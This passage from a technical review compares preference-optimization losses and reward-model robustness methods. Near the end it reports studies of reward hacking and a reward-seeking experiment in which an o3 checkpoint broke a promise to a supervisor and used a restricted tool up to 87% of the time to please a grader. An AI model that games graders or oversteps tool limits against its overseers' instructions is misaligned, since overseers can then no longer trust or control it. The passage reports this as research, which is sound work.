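RDPO requires a wider gap in implicit rewards when a pair's ratings are further apart. Developers set $c$ according to how much they trust the ratings. With $c=1$ and $z=3$, a pair whose ratings differ by 0.1 has almost no further effect on the policy, while a pair whose ratings differ by 3 still widens the implicit reward gap at half strength. ML-RDPO adds a squared-error term to DPO's loss, where $v$ is the assumed noise in the ratings. This term keeps $z$ from growing without limit, and developers can omit it for pairs without ratings.

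Viano and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored by a model such as GPT-4. They tested each on two benchmarks. RDPO scored highest in three of the six tests and was second or third in the others. They then swapped the two ratings in up to 30% of the pairs. RDPO got worse quickly when $c$ was 4 but barely changed when $c$ was 1.

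The comparison with plain DPO is probably too favourable to the new methods. Viano and colleagues tuned $c$ and $v$ but left DPO's $\beta$ at 0.1. When *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* tuned DPO on UltraFeedback, the best values of $\beta$ were 0.003 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 for Mistral 7B, from different starting checkpoints. RDPO's extra term also loosens the KL constraint. If the ratings match the true rewards, RDPO with $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 1$ has the same optimal policy as ordinary RLHF with $\beta = 0.05$, so some of RDPO's advantage could come from the looser constraint.

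### Single scores and KTO

Pointwise feedback, which gives one score to one response, can show whether that response is good in absolute terms, while LiPO's labels and gaps in ratings do not. Richemond and colleagues argue that it is also cheaper and more plentiful. Pairwise labels usually come from paid raters, while ordinary users can provide thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in much larger numbers. Choosing between two responses also becomes harder as models improve and both responses are strong.

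KTO is designed for such data. It takes its name from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and how losses weigh more heavily than gains. Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, give its loss in a form equivalent to this:

$$\text{good response: } \lambda_D\big(1-\sigma(\beta(\ell - z_0))\big) \qquad\qquad \text{bad response: } \lambda_U\big(1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-\ell))\big)$$

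Here $\ell$ is the response's log-ratio, and the reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. Training pushes the log-ratios of good responses above $z_0$ and those of bad responses below it. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ let the developer weight good and bad responses differently. Because $\sigma$ flattens at both ends, a response whose log-ratio is already far from $z_0$ has little effect on training.

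Richemond and colleagues object that KTO assumes the same normalising constant $Z(x)$ for every prompt in a batch. The constant cancels in DPO but not with a single response, so a single-response method has to estimate it or make an assumption about it.

### DRO and its value function

DRO estimates it. Richemond and colleagues write $V(x)$ for $\beta\log Z(x)$. At the optimum, a response's reward minus $V(x)$ equals $\beta$ times its log-ratio. DRO penalises the squared difference between the two sides:

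$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRO}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(r(x,y) - V(x) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^2$$

One network learns the policy and a second learns $V(x)$. Richemond and colleagues prove that the optimal policy and the correct $V$ together minimise the average loss. No other pair does if the data source can produce the same set of responses as the reference policy.

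The first section's example, with a reward of 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one, shows what $V(x)$ does. At $\beta = 1$, with both equally likely under the reference policy, $V = \log(0.5e + 0.5) = 0.62$. A good response should have a log-ratio of $1 - 0.62 = 0.38$, which gives the same probability as before, $0.5\,e^{0.38} = 0.73$. The values change with the difficulty of the prompt:

| Good responses under the reference policy | $V(x)$ | Target log-ratio of a good response | Good responses under the optimal policy |
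|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 0.84 | 23% |
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.38 | 73% |
| 90% | 0.93 | 0.07 | 96% |

A thumbs-up should therefore change the policy much more on a hard prompt than on an easy one. A single value of $V$ cannot produce this difference. If the loss used $V = 0.62$ for all three prompts, its target probabilities would add up to 63% on the hardest prompt and 137% on the easiest.

Single scores can also show that two responses to the same prompt are both poor. If both rewards are below $V(x)$, DRO makes both responses less likely. Pairwise losses do not distinguish this case from one in which both responses should become more likely.

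PPO and DRO both use a value network, but for different purposes. In PPO, the policy generates its own responses, so subtracting any prompt-specific number from the reward leaves the average update unchanged, and the value estimate only reduces noise. DRO trains on responses from another source, so an error in $V(x)$ biases the policy's updates. DRO's value network also uses some of the memory that DPO saves.

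Richemond and colleagues tested DRO on UltraFeedback with T5 models and PaLM 2 as the judge. DRO beat KTO in 63.4% of comparisons with the 770-million-parameter model and 57.5% with the 3-billion-parameter model. They also tested the constant-offset assumption in shorter training runs with the smaller model. DRO's win rate against the SFT model fell from 76.6% to 72.1% when it used one value of $V$ for a whole batch, and to 55.5% when the policy and $V$ shared a network. A version without a value network also beat the SFT model, but was weaker than full DRO.

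The experiments comparing DRO with KTO have several weaknesses. DRO received the full numerical scores, while KTO received only "good" or "bad", depending on whether a score was above the batch average, so some of DRO's advantage could come from better information instead of a better loss. KTO also performed best at $\beta = 5$, the largest value tried, so a still larger one might have worked better. The paper doesn't compare DRO with DPO or PPO. Its strongest argument for DRO is that user feedback is abundant, but the experiments used scores from an AI model, so they don't show how well DRO works with real clicks.

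### Why pointwise losses did badly in LiPO

The LiPO experiments appear to contradict DRO's results. A pointwise squared-error loss had a judge win rate of only 39.9% on TL;DR and 22.0% on the AnthropicHH dialogue task, where it scored less than half as high as LiPO-λ. Liu and colleagues concluded that label values are not enough without preference information.

Their loss is $(\psi - \beta\,\ell)^2$, where $\psi$ is the label and $\ell$ the log-ratio. Apart from a constant factor, this is DRO's loss with $V(x)$ fixed at zero. The difference is large because they set $\beta$ to 0.05. For a prompt with three equally likely responses, the targets are:

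| Label | Target log-ratio with $V=0$ | Target log-ratio with the correct $V=0.845$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 10 | −6.9 |
| 0.1 | 2 | −14.9 |

With $V=0$, even the worst response should become about seven times more likely. Since the labels in each list average 0.5, the target log-ratios average $0.5/0.05 = 10$. No policy can achieve this across responses sampled from the reference policy, because Jensen's inequality limits the average log-ratio to zero:

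$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right] \le \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right] = \log 1 = 0$$

The policy can approach the targets on its training responses only by imitating or memorising those responses, including the bad ones. In LiPO's case, the average can rise above zero because Liu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, and the policy can copy this narrower sampling.

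This explanation follows from the formulas, and neither paper tests it. It also doesn't explain the results for LiPO's second pointwise loss, a cross-entropy, which reached 49.3% on TL;DR and 25.7% on AnthropicHH, still about 18 and 19 points behind DPO. The targets of that loss for labels of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 average zero, so an impossibly high average cannot be the reason. The LiPO results are good evidence against pointwise losses without an offset, but little evidence about DRO.

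### Replacing the value network

Faye and colleagues try to keep DRO's offset without training a second network. Their method, reward partitioning, calculates $V(x)$ from the scored responses to the same prompt:

$$\hat V(x) = \beta\log\sum_j \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j|x)\,e^{r_j/\beta}$$

The true $V(x)$ has the same form but sums over every possible response. The shortcut fails completely if a prompt has only one response, because the reward then cancels out of the target and the loss trains the policy to give that response a probability of 1 whether it was good or bad. Reward partitioning therefore cannot learn from isolated thumbs-up clicks, which were the main reason for using single scores. Even with several responses, the target probabilities add up to 1 over the responses in the dataset and leave nothing for any others, which makes the method partly a form of imitation.

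With models of 77 million to 2.85 billion parameters, reward partitioning beat DRO in 83% to 85% of comparisons judged by a Mistral model and 65% to 75% of those judged by a Llama model. But DRO may not have worked properly in these experiments. For each model size and judge, reward partitioning's win rate against DRO was within about two points of its win rate against the untrained SFT model. This suggests that DRO had barely improved on the SFT model, whereas in Richemond and colleagues' tests it beat the SFT model in about 80% of comparisons. Faye and colleagues also fixed $\beta$ at 1 for every method, which was the worst of the three values Richemond and colleagues tried for KTO.

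### Pairwise and pointwise losses after equal tuning

A fairer test of pairwise and pointwise losses gives both the same data and the same amount of tuning. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* does this for eight losses. Four, including DPO and IPO, depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. The other four raise the preferred response's score and lower the rejected one's separately. All eight learn from ordinary preference pairs, so "pointwise" here describes the loss and not the feedback. The table gives the range of each group's best results:

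| Task and model | Pairwise losses | Pointwise losses |
|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Llama 3B | 90.2–91.6% | 87.2–92.6% |
| AlpacaEval, Llama 3B | 10.6–11.4% | 10.3–10.6% |
| AlpacaEval, Llama 8B | 26.8–28.3% | 20.8–23.2% |
| Mathematics, Qwen 7B | 28.9–30.2% | 28.4–29.4% |
| Mathematics, Qwen 14B | 31.5–32.8% | 30.8–31.0% |

Pairwise and pointwise losses are hard to distinguish on summarisation and with the smaller models, but every pairwise loss beats every pointwise one with Llama 8B and Qwen 14B. The gap averages about 5 points for Llama 8B, which is larger than most of the differences between pairwise losses in the first section. The mathematics results don't depend on a judge model, so the pattern is less likely to reflect a single judge's bias.

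The paper attributes the gap to prompt-specific bias, meaning that a model's scores are higher on average for some prompts than for others. Adding the same amount to both responses' scores changes a pointwise loss but not a pairwise one, so training with a pointwise loss uses some of the model's capacity to correct the average score for each prompt instead of to rank the responses. This effect should be largest when the task is hard enough for the model's capacity to matter but not so hard that every method performs poorly.

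A toy experiment with very small neural networks supports this account. When the data had no prompt-specific bias, all the losses were equally accurate. When a bonus was added to both scores for half of the prompts, the pairwise losses were more accurate for networks of intermediate size, and the gap disappeared for larger ones. Measurements on the real models fit the explanation for Llama 8B but were mixed for the 3B models.

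DRO's value function could in principle remove this disadvantage. If every reward for a prompt rises by the same amount, $V(x)$ can rise with it and the policy need not change. But the value network has to learn that adjustment from data, whereas a pairwise loss cancels the shift exactly. A developer who already has pairs therefore has little reason to split them into single scores. The eight losses did not include KTO or DRO, so it is unknown how much of the gap a learned offset would close.

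## The reward model, reward hacking and specification

In most of the experiments described so far, including those with SLiC-HF's main variant, RSO and LiPO, a trained ranking model supplied the preference labels. SLiC-HF's ranking model agreed with the human choice in 73.23% of validation comparisons of summaries, while a reward model that scored one summary at a time agreed in 71.34%. RSO's ranking model also reached 73.23% on summaries, but only 69.75% on dialogue. Random guessing would give 50%. Some of the errors are probably on pairs where people would disagree with each other, but the policy still learns from many labels that a rater would have reversed.

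The ranking model's errors can affect both training and checkpoint selection. In RSO, the model is used to calculate the rewards for rejection sampling, where β sets how far to trust them, and then to label the accepted pairs. In both RSO and LiPO, Liu and colleagues kept the policy checkpoint with the highest proxy win rate, which is calculated with the same ranking model. A high proxy win rate therefore cannot show whether the policy has improved or has learned to exploit the ranking model's mistakes. In the LiPO paper, they state that they assume reliable feedback from reward models.

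### Signs of reward hacking in the papers

SLiC-HF made summaries much longer. The SFT model's summaries averaged 24 words and the human-written references 27, while SLiC-HF's averaged 37 to 41, depending on the variant. Fine-tuning on only the best of eight samples gave an average of 28 words, so training on ranked pairs lengthened summaries far more than imitating the best samples. Longer summaries can cover more of the post, so they are not necessarily worse. Raters still preferred SLiC-HF to the SFT model at similar lengths, but its lead over PPO mostly disappeared once length was equal.

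A less obvious sign is the split between proxy and judge that Liu and colleagues call reward hacking in RSO's summarisation results. The plain hinge loss beats DPO's loss on the proxy and loses to it on the judge for all three sources of pairs. Liu and colleagues also scored the summaries with a second reward model, which they had trained on the same human comparisons as the ranking model:

| Source of pairs | Loss | Proxy | Second reward model | Judge |
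|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Plain hinge | 86.92% | 79.76% | 60.54% |
| Direct | DPO | 84.35% | 76.09% | 67.72% |
| SFT samples | Plain hinge | 90.15% | 80.19% | 67.34% |
| SFT samples | DPO | 88.63% | 78.14% | 69.02% |
| RSO samples | Plain hinge | 93.36% | 84.40% | 69.26% |
| RSO samples | DPO | 92.37% | 82.22% | 71.86% |

The second reward model also favours the hinge loss, which makes the diagnosis less certain. The two reward models may have learned the same bias from their shared data, or the judge may be biased. Human ratings can't settle this, because raters never saw the plain hinge summaries. The judge's preference for DPO is strongest with direct data, where people had labelled every pair and the ranking model was used only to choose the checkpoint. If this is reward hacking, it doesn't depend on errors specific to the ranking model.

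### How RRM changes the reward model's training data

RRM tries to make the labeller itself less vulnerable. It targets artifacts, which are features of a response that sway the preference label whatever the prompt, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. In the RRM paper, Liu and colleagues describe the label $C$ with a causal graph that has two paths:

$$(X, Y_1, Y_2) \to S \to C \qquad\qquad (Y_1, Y_2) \to A \to C$$

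Here $X$ is the prompt and $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are the responses. $S$ is how much better one response serves the prompt than the other, and $A$ is the difference in artifacts, which does not involve the prompt. A good reward model would use only the path through $S$.

It is often impossible to tell from ordinary preference data whether a reward model relies on quality or on artifacts. Both responses in a pair are on topic, so a model can ignore the prompt and still predict many labels correctly. If the preferred response is longer in 80% of pairs, always picking the longer one gives 80% accuracy. In the extreme case, quality $S$ and artifacts $A$ always rise together, with $A = S$ in every pair. If the log-odds of winning are $b_S S + b_A A$, only the sum $b_S + b_A$ then affects the predictions, so a model that relies entirely on artifacts fits the data as well as one that relies entirely on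 quality.

RRM breaks this link by borrowing responses from other prompts. Take the prompt "How long should I boil an egg?", with a preferred response, egg+, and a rejected one, egg−. RRM adds the two responses to a question about why the sky is blue (sky+ and sky−) and the two to a request for a cat's name (cat+ and cat−). Six responses give 15 possible comparisons for the egg prompt:

| Comparison | Number | Label |
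|---|---|---|
| egg+ against egg− | 1 | egg+ wins, as the rater decided |
| An egg response against a borrowed one | 8 | the egg response wins |
| Two borrowed responses | 6 | tie |

Suppose egg+, sky+ and cat+ are in bold type and the others are not. In the original pair, the bold response wins. Nine of the 15 comparisons have exactly one bold response, which wins three times, loses twice and ties four times. If a tie counts as half a win, bold responses now have a win rate of 56%, so a model gains little by relying on bold type.

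Many of the added examples were too easy, so Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of them and kept only those where its predicted probability was wrong by at least 0.2. In the egg example, an ordinary model that always chose bold type would already be right about all three of the bold response's wins. The filter would remove the two of these that are added examples, and bold type's win rate would fall to 43%. Something similar happened with length in the real data. Before the additions, about 60% of the preferred responses were longer than the rejected ones, but afterwards the preferred responses were shorter on average.

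### What RRM achieved

Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on 700,000 preference pairs and an RRM on 2.4 million examples, including the original pairs. Both started from Gemma-2-9b-it, a 9-billion-parameter model. On RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two responses, the RRM had an average accuracy of 84.15%, compared with 80.61% for the ordinary model. The RRM was less accurate on reasoning, at 90.62% compared with 94.58%. They attribute this to artifacts mattering less in mathematics and code.

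Almost all of the average gain comes from one of the four categories, Chat Hard, where accuracy rose from 51.54% to 65.57%. The changes in the other three nearly cancel out. Chat Hard includes at least 226 pairs in which the worse response answers a different or altered prompt. RRM's added examples directly train the reward model to reject such responses, so part of the gain may come from better detection of off-topic answers rather than less reliance on artifacts.

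The next test was whether better labels produce a better policy. Gemma-2-9b-it wrote five responses to each prompt, the reward model compared every pair, and the best and worst responses became a DPO pair. Liu and colleagues also trained ODIN, an earlier method that learns separate scores for quality and length and keeps the quality score independent of length. MT-Bench rates two-turn conversations out of 10, and AlpacaEval gives win rates against GPT-4:

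| Reward model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, uncorrected | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.27 | 33.46% | 41.07% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | 8.39 | 48.29% | 37.13% | 1,559 |
| RRM without ties | 8.44 | 51.73% | 43.24% | 1,722 |
| RRM | 8.31 | 52.49% | 43.31% | 1,723 |

RRM raised the length-controlled win rate by 19 points but the uncorrected rate by only 2. Its main effect was to make responses 29% shorter without lowering the uncorrected win rate. ODIN corrects only for length, yet it achieved more than three-quarters of the length-controlled gain and scored slightly higher than RRM on MT-Bench. RRM's advantage is that developers don't have to identify the artifact in advance. The tie examples contributed little, and the version of RRM without them had the highest MT-Bench score.

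To test an artifact other than length, Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred responses in the training data and trained both kinds of reward model. Gemma then wrote 8 or 64 responses per prompt, the researchers added the phrase to between 5% and 50% of them at random, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest. A reward model whose scores were unaffected by the phrase would select responses containing it about as often as they occurred. One that always scored responses with the phrase higher would select such a response 96% of the time with 64 candidates, even if only 5% of responses had the phrase. RRM selected responses with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did, and a similar test with an added emoji gave the same result. These tests cover only the selection of finished responses, and the researchers did not train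 a policy on the resulting labels.

### Where the argument for RRM falls short

Liu and colleagues also offer a proof that the added examples remove the path from artifacts to the label. The proof relies on the labels of the added examples, but the original pairs remain in the training set. In the egg example, a model could fit all 15 labels by choosing the on-topic response if there is only one, predicting a tie if there are none, and choosing the one in bold if both are on topic. When both are on topic, as they usually are when a reward model labels training data, this rule depends entirely on bold type. The candidates in the planted-phrase test were all written for the right prompt, so the test suggests that real networks do not simply learn this rule. The case for RRM therefore rests more on its experiments than on the proof.

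The added labels can also be wrong. RRM assumes that a rejected response is still acceptable for its own prompt, so it labels that response as better than any off-topic one. If the rejected response contains dangerous instructions, RRM teaches the reward model to prefer them to a harmless but irrelevant answer. It also labels a safe and an unsafe response as a tie when both are borrowed from other prompts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest filtering the examples with a safety model. The safety score on RewardBench still rose from 78.54% to 83.90%, so these problems did not outweigh the benefits on that benchmark. But some qualities, including safety, should count regardless of the prompt, and RRM cannot distinguish them from artifacts.

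RRM cannot correct a bias that depends on the prompt. Suppose a user presents a mistaken calculation and asks for comments, and raters prefer the response that praises it. The praise is flattery only because of what that user wrote. RRM's added examples correctly teach the reward model to prefer this response to an irrelevant one, such as a cat's name, but none of them shows that an honest correction would be better. Similarly, RRM might weaken a general preference for confident wording, but it doesn't show the reward model which confident answers are wrong.

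### Later tests of reward models

Random responses from other prompts are also a weak way to search for a reward model's mistakes. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to find these mistakes, rewarding it when the target reward model gave a response a high score but a second reward model gave it a low one. In tests on three leading reward models, human judges considered the policy's response worse in 79% to 100% of pairs, although the target had scored it higher. One target gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to long text with gibberish in the middle, and a third to text without punctuation. In a separate test on 128 prompts, the responses RRM borrows from other prompts never exposed a mistake in an ordinary reward model.

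Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 successful attacks to the training data as rejected responses and repeated the process once. With the resulting reward model, the policy stayed above its starting quality for two to three times as many reinforcement learning steps as with a conventional one. They found RRM to be a strong baseline, but training with it was less stable. The two methods can work together because they add different examples. Adversarial training takes about three times as much computing time as standard RLHF, and it misses any error that both reward models share.

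RewardHackBench tests subtler failures. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, assembled 1,203 pairs of a good response and a flawed one, covering 13 patterns of reward hacking. For the legal and policy questions, two attorneys wrote or revised the good responses, and GPT-5-mini introduced one flaw into each while keeping the length and structure similar. Eight open reward models chose the good response in 68% to 84% of the test pairs overall, but their results varied widely by pattern:

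| Flaw in the worse response | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Removes necessary caveats | 21% | 77% |
| Cites invented sources | 34% | 98% |
| Answers a neighbouring prompt | 45% | 90% |
| Omits part of a legal test | 46% | 79% |
| Bends the reasoning towards the user's preferred outcome | 51% | 99% |
| States factual errors confidently | 62% | 81% |

Larger models were not consistently better. None of the eight models was trained with RRM, so the benchmark does not measure how much RRM would help. RRM's added examples directly address answers to neighbouring prompts, but they do not train a model to penalise answers that omit part of a legal test or distort their reasoning to suit the user.

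The same paper proposes a repair that needs no retraining. The method finds the directions in a reward model's internal representation that separate flawed responses from good ones, then removes their influence on the final score. Accuracy on the targeted patterns rose by 21 points on average. However, the method needs examples of each pattern, and the experiments did not include training a policy with the repaired models.

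### A perfect model of raters' choices

All of these methods try to make the reward model's score match what people would choose. Even if the match were perfect, those choices might not describe what the developer wants the policy to do, which is the problem of specification. Raters make mistakes, disagree and often lack the knowledge to check an answer. A specification error can exist without the gap between score and human judgement that a policy exploits in reward hacking.

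The optimal policy can also exaggerate a modest majority preference. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a brief answer and 40% a detailed one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a perfect reward model scores the brief answer higher by $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$. If the reference policy produces both equally often and β is 0.1, the optimal policy produces the brief answer 98% of the time. If 70% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer because they cannot check it, the same calculation gives that answer a probability above 99.9%. A larger β would make both results less extreme, but it would also weaken the policy's response to correct labels.

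RRM does not avoid this problem, because deciding what counts as an artifact is also a specification choice. Bold headings, for example, help some readers and distract others, and comparing two irrelevant responses cannot show which readers the policy should serve.

### Methods without a separate reward model

DPO trained on human comparisons has no learned labeller to exploit, but the policy can still learn artifacts directly from the human choices. SLiC-HF's direct variant, which also trained on human labels alone, produced the longest summaries of any variant, at 41 words. DRO's value function adjusts for how good responses to a prompt usually are, but it does not correct undeserved scores. If users click thumbs-up on flattery, DRO will make flattery more likely.

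These methods can also over-optimise, meaning quality falls as training moves the policy further from the reference policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports this for DPO, IPO and SLiC in models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Tang and colleagues also saw quality rise and then fall with all six of their losses. DPO's unbounded implicit rewards may contribute, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because IPO over-optimises too, even though its loss has a finite target. Neither study included DRO.

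### Policies that learn what the grader rewards

A policy might also learn to pursue the grader's approval as a general strategy. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, this policy looks the same as one that has learned the behaviour itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. The researchers took checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards one behaviour and the users or developers want the opposite. They fine-tuned the other on documents with these preferences reversed. If both copies follow the grader's supposed preference, the policy is sensitive to what it has learned about the grader.

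In one test from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it cannot finish the task without it. A late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. The model's tendency to side with the grader on coding-style choices also rose during training, though the strength of the trend varied between tests.

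The results from Højmark and colleagues show why a high score from an accurate grader does not establish what a policy has learned. They studied reinforcement learning, not the losses in Joshi's papers, so their results do not show that DPO or DRO has the same effect.
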